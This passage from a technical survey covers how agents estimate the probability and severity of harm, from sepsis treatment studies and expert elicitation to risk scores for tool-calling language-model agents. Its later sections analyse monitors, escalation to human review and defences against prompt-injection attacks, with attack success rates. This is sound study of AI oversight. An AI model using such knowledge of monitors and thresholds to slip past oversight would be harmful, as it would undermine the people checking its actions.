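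Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) reply more thoroughly in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. They studied when to add the drug vasopressin for patients already on norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor. They learned a rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and checked it on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. Under the rule, 87% of those patients would have received vasopressin, but only 31% did. The odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

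To adjust for severity, they weighted each decision by the inverse of its probability given the patient's recorded condition. In the dosing example, one mild case in five received the high dose, so each of those patients counts five times. Each severe case on the high dose counts 1.25 times. The weighted death rates are 17% for the high dose and 22.5% for the low dose, which correctly ranks the high dose as safer. This method adjusts only for differences between patients that appear in the records.

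Kalimouttou and colleagues therefore calculated an E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the whole result:

E = R + √(R(R − 1))

With deaths this common, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.90. R is its inverse, 1.11, which gives an E-value of 1.46. A factor that made both following the rule and surviving about 46% more likely could account for the entire benefit. One that made both about 27% more likely would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. Either seems plausible in intensive care, where the records used here don't include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control.

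They also ran two tests in which there should be no real effect, such as whether following the rule predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours. Neither test found a significant association, but the odds ratio in the odd-even test was 1.17, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44, so that test could have missed a bias as large as the reported benefit. The benefit was no longer significant when they used two-hour steps or gave the parts of the reward equal weight.

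Researchers often validate a model on another hospital's records. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) did this with the records of 4,404 Amsterdam patients, and *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model for steroid doses on a second US database. Such tests can show that a pattern isn't peculiar to one hospital, but they do little about confounding, because doctors elsewhere also give sicker patients stronger treatment.

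### Counterfactual harm

A patient in a dead-end can die even if the treatment made no difference. Li, Wu and Shi (2026) use a stricter definition of harm in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where a treatment harms a patient if the outcome is worse than it would have been under a reference treatment.

The treatment with the best average outcome can harm many people in this sense. In Li and colleagues' example, four patients face a choice between surgery and medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, but leaves two of the four patients worse off at each step than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 but lowers the average harm rate from 1/2 to 1/4.

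Their method estimates the harm rate for each treatment in each state and subtracts a penalty from the recorded outcome:

adjusted outcome = outcome − β × harm rate

where β sets the weight on harm. An ordinary algorithm, fitted Q-iteration, then learns a policy from the adjusted outcomes by repeatedly fitting its value estimates to the recorded steps. The penalty is the same for all patients in the same recorded state, so the method can't tell which of them a treatment would harm.

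The harm rate is hard to estimate because each patient receives only one of the two treatments at a time. If outcomes are normally distributed, it is

harm rate = Φ((r′ − r) / σ), with σ² = v² + v′² − 2ρvv′

where r and r′ are the average outcomes under the new and reference treatments, v and v′ are their standard deviations, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The correlation ρ describes whether patients who do well on one treatment would also do well on the other. Records can't reveal it.

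Suppose the new treatment averages 10 and the reference 8, each with a standard deviation of 3. The harm rate is 32% if ρ is 0, 25% if ρ is 0.5, and zero if ρ is 1. With β at 7, the new treatment's adjusted average is 7.8 if ρ is 0 and 8.2 if ρ is 0.5. Only the latter exceeds the reference's 8, so the choice of treatment depends on ρ, which nobody can measure. Li and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis over a plausible range of ρ.

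Li and colleagues tested the method on HIV treatment records for 8,916 synthetic patients. Across nine combinations of β and ρ, it reduced the estimated harm rate from 26.8% to between 6.5% and 13.0%. The average outcome fell by 6% to 19% compared with the policy that ignored harm, but stayed well above the outcome of the treatments in the data. The harm figures come from the same kind of estimate that the method tries to minimise, so they don't confirm that fewer patients would be worse off. The method also assumes no unrecorded confounding, which Li and colleagues acknowledge can't be verified from observational data.

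### Evidence from clinical trials

Researchers can use patient records to check whether flagged patients die more often and how early the flags appear. They need to compare randomly assigned groups to find out whether a different treatment would have saved those patients, or whether showing doctors the flags would help.

Results for sepsis alerts show why the second question needs its own test. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of the TREWS warning system across more than 590,000 patient encounters. The death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. But the response times were not randomly assigned, and a short-staffed ward might both respond late and lose more patients. The same review reports that another widely used system, the Epic Sepsis Model, detected only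 33% of cases in an independent check, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarises a trial that switched on a septic shock alert at different sites in random order. The trial's main measure of early treatment was 39.0% in one condition and 38.9% in the other. The alert had no material effect on shock or time to antibiotics.

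*Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and Howe, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients to early vasopressors with less fluid, or to more fluid with later vasopressors. Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. Fluid on the lungs was less common with early vasopressors (0.6% against 5.0%). Because doctors did not choose who received which strategy, severity of illness could not distort this comparison as it distorts comparisons based on patient records. However, the trial compared two fixed strategies, so a policy that adapts to each patient could still do better than either.

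No trial of either dead-end method seems to have appeared. Kalimouttou and colleagues say their vasopressin rule also needs randomised trials before doctors use it. There are reasons to doubt the rule. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal of their study, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, which discusses another 2025 study of large public databases, concludes that outcomes depend more on the severity of shock than on any time limit for starting the drug.

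Two trials directly test when to start vasopressin. The University of Aberdeen lists VASSPR, which randomises groups of patients to a lower or higher threshold for adding the drug. Veeva's *Early versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* describes a 300-patient trial that randomises whether a prompt to start vasopressin appears at a lower or higher dose of norepinephrine. Both trials test fixed thresholds, so even a clear benefit from starting early would not show that the learned rule works.

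## Studies of expert judgement about probability and severity

The designers of a new robot may have no accident records, physical trials or simulator they trust, but they can still ask people who know about forklifts, brakes and yards. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, consider expert judgement suitable for quantities that someone could measure in principle but not in practice, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans. The risk of a collision in an unbuilt yard is similar.

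### The classical model

In 1988, Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a method, now known as the classical model, that tests experts before relying on them. Each expert estimates the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for every uncertain quantity. An engineer whose estimates are 20, 80 and 400 collisions in 10,000 crossings is giving a 5% chance to fewer than 20 collisions and a 5% chance to more than 400.

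The experts answer calibration questions in the same way. These are questions from the experts' own field whose true answers the analysts know, or soon will, but the experts don't. For the robot, one question might be how many collisions another firm's robots had last year, with the answer taken from an unpublished report. General-knowledge questions are no substitute, because experts do no better on them than other people and the results don't predict how well the experts will do in their own field.

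Each expert gets two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, tests calibration. If an expert's 90% ranges are well calibrated, about one true value in ten should fall outside them. On ten questions, a well-calibrated expert has a 7% chance of three or more misses, a 1% chance of four or more, and a 0.2% chance of five or more. An expert's score is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would miss at least as many. The second score, informativeness, measures how concentrated the expert's answers are compared with a broad background distribution. Without it, an expert could do well by giving uselessly wide ranges.

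The analysts multiply the two scores and weight the experts in proportion to the result. Anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off gets no weight, and the analysts set the cut-off where the combined estimate scores best. Suppose three engineers answer ten questions and the cut-off is 0.05:

| Engineer | Misses | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
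| A | 1 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 82% |
| B | 3 | 0.07 | 1.0 | 0.07 | 18% |
| C | 5 | 0.002 | 1.5 | 0.002 | 0% |

(This example counts only misses, but the full score also checks how the true values fall around the medians.) C has the narrowest ranges, but they can't make up for missing half the answers. Narrow ranges usually can't offset poor statistical accuracy, because informativeness typically varies by a factor of about three within a panel, while statistical accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude.

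The last step is to average the engineers' distributions using these weights. If A gives a 10% chance that the collision risk is above 5%, B gives 30% and C gives 90%, the weighted average is 13.5%, compared with 43% if the weights were equal.

When analysts combine experts' judgements, averaging percentiles instead of distributions can mislead. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which neither expert believes. In another of their examples, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for Salmonella. The true number was 200, or 1.8%. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close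 to 200, whether or not the experts were weighted by performance.

### An estimate of severity

The method works for losses as well as probabilities. Colson and Cooke describe a 2012 study by John Rothlisberger and colleagues of the damage from invasive species that ships brought into the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 calibration questions and 41 questions about the quantities of interest. Their statistical accuracy ranged from 0.45 to less than one in 100 million, and the expert with the lowest score gave the most informative answers. The method gave weight to only two of the nine experts.

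The experts' weighted judgements gave a median loss to sport fishing of $106 million a year, with a 5% chance of a loss above $800 million. An agent that received only the median would have no warning of a loss more than seven times as large. Rothlisberger and colleagues left wildlife viewing out of the total because the experts were extremely uncertain about it, which has the same effect on the total as assuming no loss.

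### How accurate the experts were

Colson and Cooke (2018) reviewed 33 studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts. Only 87 of the 320 experts (27%) had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, and more than half scored below 0.005. About a fifth of the panels had no expert above 0.05. A later set of 49 studies with 530 experts had similar results, with about three-quarters of the experts scoring below 0.05.

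Even the 27% may overstate how many experts are well calibrated, because a ten-question test can fail to detect moderate overconfidence. An expert whose "90%" ranges contain the truth only 80% of the time has just a 12% chance of four or more misses, which is enough to fail on misses alone.

Choosing experts by reputation doesn't reliably identify those who perform best. According to Colson and Cooke, a review of six panels found that experts' rankings of one another were related to experience and publication record but not to performance on the questions.

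### Does weighting work on new questions?

Performance weighting beat equal weighting on the calibration questions in nearly every study, but this is weak evidence because the weights came from the same questions. The proper test would compare the two methods on the quantities the experts were hired to estimate, but analysts seldom learn the true values of those quantities and did not have them for any of the 33 studies.

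Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the method on questions not used to set the weights. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) argued that this test is biased against weighting. Removing a question raises the weight of the experts who answered it badly, which gives them more influence on the prediction for that question. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) illustrates this with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and the other at 20%. If half of the tosses are heads, the two get equal weight and together predict 50%. If one tail is removed, the expert who favours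 heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined chance of the missing tail falls to 32%. The same happens whichever toss is removed, so the test makes weighting look worse than it is.

Cooke instead split the questions in half and used each half to set weights for the other. Performance weighting won 20 of 26 comparisons. He put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.12%, but that is the probability of at least 21 wins. The probability of at least 20 is 0.47%, which is still low, but this calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, and two from the same panel are not fully independent.

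The 2017 paper used 80% of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, and averaged the results over every such split. Performance weighting did better in 26 of 33 studies, and in 23 when splits of all sizes were included. Cooke and colleagues later reported that it did better in 42 of 49 studies.

These wins are for the product of the two scores. On statistical accuracy alone, performance weighting did somewhat worse than equal weighting. In the 49 studies, its average accuracy score on new questions was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weighting, where a perfectly accurate expert would average 0.5. It won on the combined score because its estimates were much more informative. That is a good trade for many purposes, but a designer who mainly needs a reliable upper limit on risk might still prefer the wider ranges that equal weighting gives.

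Bolger and Rowe (2014), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, objected that calibration questions may mostly reward skill at expressing uncertainty, an argument Rae and Alexander (2017) summarise in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*. A well-calibrated person who knows little about the subject can then outscore a more knowledgeable but overconfident expert, and Bolger and Rowe saw no reason to expect that advantage to carry over to the real questions. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that the weights given to experts are meant to reward calibration, and that he saw no reason why calibration shouldn't carry over. He also complained that the critics had not used the public data on expert performance. They responded with *There is Data, and then there is Data* (Bolger and Rowe, 2015), arguing in the subtitle that only experiments can settle the matter.

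Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi tested whether luck could explain the differences between experts. For each panel, they shuffled the answers to each question among the members 1,000 times. If luck alone explained the differences, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Experts therefore differ in ways that persist from one calibration question to the next. This doesn't answer Bolger and Rowe, because the test used only calibration questions. Equal weights seem a reasonable default when good calibration questions are unavailable, and performance weights seem reasonable when the calibration questions closely resemble the real ones.

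### Expertise about rare accidents

Designers most need expert judgement for serious accidents, but it is probably least reliable there. Rae and Alexander point out that expertise develops through practice with feedback, and that people who estimate the risk of rare accidents hardly ever find out whether they were right. The failure rates that safety standards require are often too low for anyone to demonstrate. Even insurance underwriters did only slightly better than lay people when judging death rates of a kind they saw at work.

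Rae and Alexander conclude that experts plausibly deserve special weight only on local causes that they understand well. A brake engineer may know the robot's stopping distance on wet concrete, but probably has no comparable basis for estimating how often the robot will kill someone. Designers could ask the engineer for that distance and feed it into a model of the yard. However, the evidence on whether splitting a forecast into parts improves it is mixed, and the model can be wrong.

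The wording of the question also matters. People who start from a best guess tend to adjust it too little, so Rae and Alexander suggest asking for upper and lower bounds instead of a best estimate followed by its uncertainty. They also warn that experts who choose the same phrase, such as "medium likelihood", may have quite different probabilities in mind.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations rely on risk matrices, which are tables with categories of probability along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Many pairs get the same rating despite very different risks, and in some pairs the smaller risk gets the higher rating.

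Suppose the robot's designers call a probability high if it is above 10% and a severity high if it is above 100. A hazard is low risk if both are low, medium if one is high, and high if both are:

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a gatepost | 9% | 90 | 8.1 | Low |
| Scuffing a parcel | 30% | 5 | 1.5 | Medium |

The gatepost has more than five times the expected harm of the scuffed parcel but gets the lower rating, because it is just under both boundaries. A collision with a 2% probability and a severity of 200 would also be rated medium, with an expected harm of 4. A designer who especially fears large losses could defend rating that collision above the gatepost, but it is much harder to defend rating the parcel above the gatepost.

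*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox that uses a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, which adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. Another spills 10 pounds once a week. The standard would arguably rate the first as medium and the second as high.

Risk matrices do worst when probability and severity are negatively correlated, so that more severe hazards are less likely. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains Cox's argument with a two-by-two matrix in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. If both scales run from 0 to 1 with the boundary at 0.5, and the constant is 0.75, a hazard with a severity between 0.25 and 0.5 is low on both scales, so it is rated low. Its frequency times severity is between 0.125 and 0.141. Every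 other hazard is high on one scale and is rated medium, but its product is below 0.125. The matrix therefore misorders every pair of hazards with different ratings, whereas random guessing would order about half of them correctly.

The blog Eight to Late (2009) notes that negative correlations between probability and severity are quite common. They probably also occur among a robot's candidate actions, since designers tend to remove any action that is both likely to go wrong and very harmful.

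Some users create another problem by numbering the categories and multiplying the numbers. The numbers only show the categories' order, so their products have no definite meaning. On five-point scales numbered from 1 to 5, a hazard in the lowest probability category and the highest severity category scores 1 × 5 = 5, while one in the second-lowest category on both scales scores 2 × 2 = 4. Numbering from 0 reverses the order, because the scores become 0 × 4 = 0 and 1 × 1 = 1. Krisper lists both numberings among those in use.

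Vatanpour and colleagues offer a qualified defence of risk matrices. They applied a matrix to 12 infections that a blood transfusion could transmit, using Canadian data in which frequency and severity correlated at −0.81. The matrix put the higher risks in the higher category for the real infections, and an error of the kind Cox described appeared only after they added artificial hazards. They conclude that a matrix can inform decisions but should not drive them, and that it can help people discuss which risks are high and which are low.

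This is a fair defence of using matrices to sort hazards that differ enormously. The infections' frequencies ranged from less than one in a million to 90%, but risks within the low category still differed by a factor of 1,000. An agent usually chooses between a few actions with much closer risks, and a rating of "medium" doesn't give it a probability to update after a crash.

### Turning an expert's view into a prior

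A probability with a stated range can serve as the prior in the counting method that agents use to learn transition probabilities. The designers treat the expert's view as if it were a record of past trials:

estimate = (expert's crashes + observed crashes) / (expert's trials + observed trials)

Suppose the robot has had one crash in 50 trials, which on its own suggests a risk of 2%. If the designers treat the expert's view as worth 100 trials with one crash, the estimate is 2/150, or 1.3%. If they treat it as worth 1,000 trials with one crash, it is 2/1,050, or 0.19%. With a 1% limit on risk, the action is allowed only under the second prior, even though the evidence from the yard is the same.

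The expert's percentiles determine how many trials the expert's view counts for. A view worth 100 trials with one crash has a median of 0.7% and a 95th percentile of 3%, while one worth 1,000 trials with one crash has a median of 0.07% and a 95th percentile of 0.3%. The low scores for statistical accuracy matter so much to a learning agent because an expert who gives too narrow a range adds hundreds of imaginary trials to the record. If the true risk is 2%, the robot would need about 900 real crossings, with 18 crashes, before the estimate based on the 1,000-trial view rose even to 1%.

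Keeping both views as separate possibilities gives some protection. Suppose two experts hold these views and start with equal weight. One crash in 50 trials is about five times as probable under the first view as under the second, so their weights become 83% and 17%, and the combined estimate is 1.1%. A single crash shifts most of the weight away from the confident expert, but this works only if at least one expert gave a realistic range.

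The designers can update severity estimates in a similar way. If they give an expert's estimate of 200 per collision the weight of ten observed collisions, and then observe two collisions with severities of 50 and 110, the new average is (10 × 200 + 50 + 110) / 12 = 180. They still need the expert's upper percentiles for the worst collisions.

### A theorem about imperfect priors

Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give an early theoretical result on how a prior's quality affects safety. Their agent sometimes explores by choosing an action at random. A prior flags certain actions as unsafe, and if the agent picks one of these, it chooses again with probability ρ. The theorem compares the chance of an unsafe exploratory action with and without the prior:

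ratio = 1 − ρ × (A × C − U) / (A − U)

Here A is the number of actions, U is the number of unsafe actions, and C is the prior's correctness, the probability that it flags an action that really is unsafe. With ten actions, two of them unsafe, a correctness of 90% and ρ at 0.95, the ratio is 0.17, so the share of exploratory moves that are unsafe falls from 20% to about 3%. By the formula, a prior helps only if its correctness is higher than the share of actions that are unsafe. In this example that share is 20%, which is also the correctness of a prior that flags two of the ten actions at random.

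Karimpanal and colleagues write that false alarms merely slow down learning, but this holds only if they are rare. The proof assumes that the agent always has A − U actions left to choose from, where A is the number of actions and U is the number of unsafe ones, so the prior must flag exactly U actions. Suppose it flags one of two unsafe actions and five of eight safe ones. Four actions remain, one of them unsafe, so an agent that always follows the prior and picks at random among them chooses an unsafe action 25% of the time, compared with 20% if it ignores the prior. An expert who objects to nearly everything could have the same effect.

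The theorem also uses "unsafe" in a weak sense, to mean that an action's value in the prior is below the average for that state. It does not cover the probability or severity of harm.

In simulated navigation tasks, the prior reduced collisions and steps into water. Karimpanal and colleagues also changed the layout of one environment in four ways and used the old prior as a starting point for learning a new prior. The old prior helped in three layouts. In the fourth, where most obstacles had moved two cells up and to the right, it made the initial errors slightly larger. An expert whose knowledge comes from a different environment could mislead a robot in a similar way.

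These priors came from tasks the agent had already learned, not from people. Mitta and colleagues set the priors for the slippery bridge themselves. Neither study took probabilities of harm from experts, gave them to a learning agent and counted the accidents that followed. The evidence for using experts' risk estimates in reinforcement learning is therefore mainly indirect, drawn from expert panels in other fields and from agents whose priors came from other sources.

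## Tests of risk scores for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as an email client, a payment service or a file editor. Each tool call it proposes is a candidate action, so the agent, like the delivery robot, needs an estimate of how likely the action is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be.

Recorded failures are scarce, partly because most tool calls can do little damage. *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of research on Anthropic's agents, reports that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The possible harms are also too varied to list in full. The robot's designers can list collisions and scuffed parcels, but a language-model agent can use the same email tool to confirm a lunch or leak a customer list.

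### Where the scores come from

Designers can set a severity for each tool by hand, ask a language model how likely and how severe the harm would be, or calibrate a failure probability against recorded outcomes. Many systems combine these methods.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reprints a rubric for the second approach, taken from ToolEmu, a test with 144 tasks and simulated tools. A grading model judges whether harm was possible or likely and whether it was mild or severe, then gives one score from 0 (worst) to 3. A likely mild harm and a possible severe harm both score 1. The rubric therefore has the same flaw as risk matrices, because an agent that will probably order a shirt in the wrong size gets the same score as one that might send a large sum to the wrong account.

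The score also depends on the grader. When Plaut had two models grade the same runs, the agent Llama 3.3 70B averaged 1.58 with one and 0.98 with the other. The graders also ranked GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 nano in opposite orders. One rated GPT-4.1 slightly safer (1.77 against 1.67), and the other rated it clearly less safe (1.34 against 1.72).

Models agree more closely when they only have to rank hazards by severity. *CAPSafe* (2026) had two models score hazards from 1 to 10, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.94. People agreed with the order in 28 of 30 pairs, although the hazards in each pair came from different severity levels, which made the comparison easier. As with a risk matrix, a correct order doesn't justify multiplying the scores by a probability.

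### Probability times consequence in CASEL

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines a calibrated probability of failure with a severity, called "consequence", that is set by hand on a scale from 0 to 1. A tool call counts as a failure if it is wrong, for example because it breaks a policy or relies on outdated information.

The risk score r of a tool call is its expected harm, which is its failure probability times its severity. The probability comes from a raw score, such as the agent's confidence, which is converted using isotonic regression, a method that fits a non-decreasing curve to past scores and failures. The severity is a fixed value for the tool, based on things like write access and sensitive data, multiplied by a factor for the number of records or the amount of money involved.

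A threshold filter can only allow a call or forbid it. CASEL can run the call, check it first, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) or ask a person to approve it. Reversibility determines which options are open. A sandbox suits a file edit, but an irreversible payment needs approval, because nobody can rehearse the real transfer and then undo it. Among the open options, CASEL picks the one with the lowest cost:

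cost = γ × r + λ × computing + μ × interruption

where γ is the share of failures that gets past the option, and λ and μ are weights. Zhang and colleagues assume that γ is 1 for running the call, 0.42 for checking it, 0.15 for a sandbox and 0.04 for human approval. With their basic weights, three calls that each have a 20% chance of being wrong come out as follows:

| Call | Severity | Risk score | Run | Check | Sandbox | Ask a person |
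|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search a database | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.024 | – | – |
| Edit a file | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.080 | 0.054 | 0.045 | – |
| Transfer money | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.180 | 0.096 | – | 0.061 |

CASEL runs the search, tries the edit in a sandbox and asks a person about the transfer. A filter based only on the probability would treat all three actions alike. The design also includes asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request, refreshing stale information and declining to act, but the simulations never used the last two.

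### A threshold with a guarantee

A designer may want a limit on the harm from calls that nobody checks. Zhang and colleagues offer a rule for this. The agent runs a call directly only if its risk score is at or below a threshold, and the designer picks the highest threshold that satisfies

average loss + √(ln(K/δ) / (2n)) ≤ ε

The average loss covers the n recorded calls that the system would have run directly. The loss is the call's severity if it failed and zero otherwise. ε is the limit, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong, and K is the number of thresholds the designer tried. The square root is a safety margin that grows with K to allow for the optimizer's curse.

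In the test, K was 20, δ was 10% and there were 40,000 records. The system ran 69% of calls directly, so n was about 27,600 and the margin was about 0.010. The true average loss was only 0.0048, so most of the certified limit of 0.015 was margin. With n at 1,000, the margin would be 0.051, more than ten times that loss. The true loss did not exceed the limit in any of the tests.

The guarantee holds only if the designer fixes the scoring method and the list of thresholds before collecting the records. The records must be independent draws from the same mix of calls that the agent will propose in use, and must not include those used for calibration. Calls within a task influence each other, so each task can supply only one record, and 40,000 records require 40,000 tasks. If a new tool or an attacker changes the mix of calls, the guarantee no longer holds. The limit applies to the average over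 all calls run directly, so one kind of call can far exceed it.

*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes a related threshold in KnowNo, a robot planner. A language model scores several candidate actions, and the planner keeps those above a threshold calibrated on instructions with known answers. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks for help. The user chooses how often the remaining set must include the correct action. This limits how often the robot makes mistakes, but treats harmless and dangerous mistakes the same.

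### The simulation

Zhang and colleagues tested CASEL without the threshold, in a simulation run with 20 random seeds. Each run had 6,000 test tasks of 20 calls each, or 120,000 calls in total. Of these calls, 58% only read data, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. A task counted as harmful if at least one call with a severity of 0.45 or more failed. Every method below except the first used the same amount of computing on checks.

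| Method | Harmful tasks | Tasks without any error | Calls sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.76% | 29.5% | 0% |
| Rank by failure probability | 14.75% | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| Rank by severity | 4.38% | 43.5% | 13.8% |
| Rank by probability × severity | 5.82% | 46.3% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 47.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL, checking only | 15.53% | 46.6% | 0% |
| CASEL with a task budget | 11.82% | 45.8% | 4.3% |

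CASEL halved the share of harmful tasks compared with ranking by uncertainty. Most of that gain comes from taking severity into account at all, since the plain product did slightly better than CASEL. CASEL's cost rule reduced interruptions, sending about 30% fewer calls to a person than the plain product did.

Ranking calls by severity alone produced the fewest harmful tasks, but the simulation's design almost guaranteed this. The ranking sent 13.8% of calls to a person and only 14% were irreversible, so a person saw nearly all the irreversible ones. The simulation also assumed that approval removes 96% of failures. If the 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is typical, a real agent could do the same with one interruption per 125 calls, provided it could recognise the irreversible ones.

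### Why the task budget did worse

The budget version adds up the risk scores of the calls it runs directly, and stops running calls directly when the total would exceed 0.08. This raised the share of harmful tasks from 7.02% to 11.82%, even though it seems like the remedy for per-step filters that allow too much total risk.

The budget runs out late in a task, even if the remaining calls carry little risk. Suppose ten calls with scores of 0.008 each have used it up and the next call is a lookup with a score of 0.002. The agent must then check the lookup, which prevents an expected harm of about 0.001. The same check on a call with a score of 0.1 would prevent 0.058, fifty times as much. Both versions had the same amount of computing, so checks on harmless late calls left less of it for dangerous ones.

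The budget's record of harm was also unreliable. For 54% of the calls that were run directly, the true expected harm was higher than the recorded score, because calibrated estimates are right on average but can be too low for individual calls. The budget also excluded harm from calls that had gone through a check, a sandbox or a person, and these calls caused about half of all the harm.

This is evidence against a budget that the agent spends in order of arrival. The shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues divide the budget among future states in advance, and the simulation did not test any method like this.

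All of these results depend on how effective the checks are, which Zhang and colleagues assumed and plan to measure in future work. When they halved the assumed effectiveness of every option, CASEL's share of harmful tasks tripled to 21.0%, and its lead over ranking by uncertainty shrank from 7.7 percentage points to 3.3. A real reviewer who sees one call in twelve might well approve some without reading them. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the order of the methods than for any of the percentages.

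### The highest of several hand-set scores

*FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses hand-set scores to protect agents that handle loans, insurance and other financial work. Its rules apply to the user's messages and each proposed tool call. A call that only reads data gets 0.10, one with the highest level of permission gets 0.80, and a dangerous parameter or a sign of coercion gets 0.85. The step's score is the highest that any rule gives.

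Jia and colleagues describe these numbers as "manually specified severity priors, not fitted parameters". The score measures how alarming a step looks. Because it takes the maximum of these numbers, three moderate warnings count no more than one, and a read-only lookup after a suspicious message (0.85) outranks an ordinary call with the highest permission (0.80), although the call can do far more damage.

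Risk scores add up across steps. An inexpensive language model normally judges each call, but a stronger model takes over if the last five scores total more than 1. In one example, five steps of an attack each score 0.22, which doesn't look serious alone, but the total reaches 1.10 at the fifth step and the agent hands the case to a person.

FinHarness was tested on 107 attacks and 107 legitimate cases. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.3% to 15.0%, while the share of legitimate cases approved, already low at 41.1%, fell to 39.3%. The risk scores may account for little of the improvement. A strong judge used at every step, without any of the rules, let 17.8% of attacks through. That is three more attacks than with FinHarness, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.664).

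A version that used both the rules and the strong judge at every step let only 8.4% through, so the rules probably do give the judge useful information. It called the strong judge 646 times, compared with 138 for the standard version. The summed scores mainly save money on judging. Jia and colleagues ran each case once, and they caution that the results don't cover an attacker who knows the rules.

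### Averaging the worst outcomes

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, try to account for rare, severe outcomes. They first calculate a cost from hand-set rules:

cost = base × operation × destination × personal data + name penalty

The base score is 0.5, 2, 6 or 12, depending on how dangerous the tool's name and inputs look. A tool with both "send" and "email" in its name gets 12. Sending multiplies the score by 1.8, and an outside address multiplies it by another 1.8, so an email to an outside address scores 38.9 if it contains no personal data. The budget for the whole task is 20. The agent could hardly email anyone unless the score was lowered in the next stage, where a language model scores the call in context.

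The system then generates 200 possible outputs for the same action, scores each for harm and averages the worst 5% or so. If that average exceeds the remaining budget, it rejects the action and tries another. After about three failed attempts, it gives a fixed safe reply and stops.

Higher costs get more weight in the average, but the largest weight is only about 5% above the smallest, so this is almost the same as CVaR. Yet removing the weights raised the success rate of one type of attack on Llama3-70B from 43.5% to 50.5% and cut the success rate on ordinary tasks from 58% to 48%. Such a small difference in weights can hardly explain these changes, so either the results are noisy or the comparison changed something else as well.

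The "worst outcomes" are also the highest costs the scorer assigned to model-generated text. If the scorer doesn't detect a harm, the costs of all 200 samples will omit it.

Pan and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 36.68% and a miss rate of 3.93%, using GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark. These rates describe how tasks ended, so the risk scorer's own error rates remain unknown. The false-alarm rate exactly equals the share of tasks the agent did not complete (it completed 63.32%), and the miss rate exactly equals the share of attacks that succeeded. The same table also lists a false-alarm rate of 43.26% for an agent with no defence, which has no alarm to raise.

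The fall in the rate of successful attacks from 47.51% to 3.93% is impressive. There was less room for improvement with the newer GPT-5.2, where the rate fell from 6.78% to 1.36%. Neither result shows that the shared budget helped. Pan and colleagues tested the system without the budget, but that removed the filter altogether. Comparing the budget with a separate limit for each step would have been more informative, particularly given what happened to CASEL's budget.

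### Whether models respond to severity

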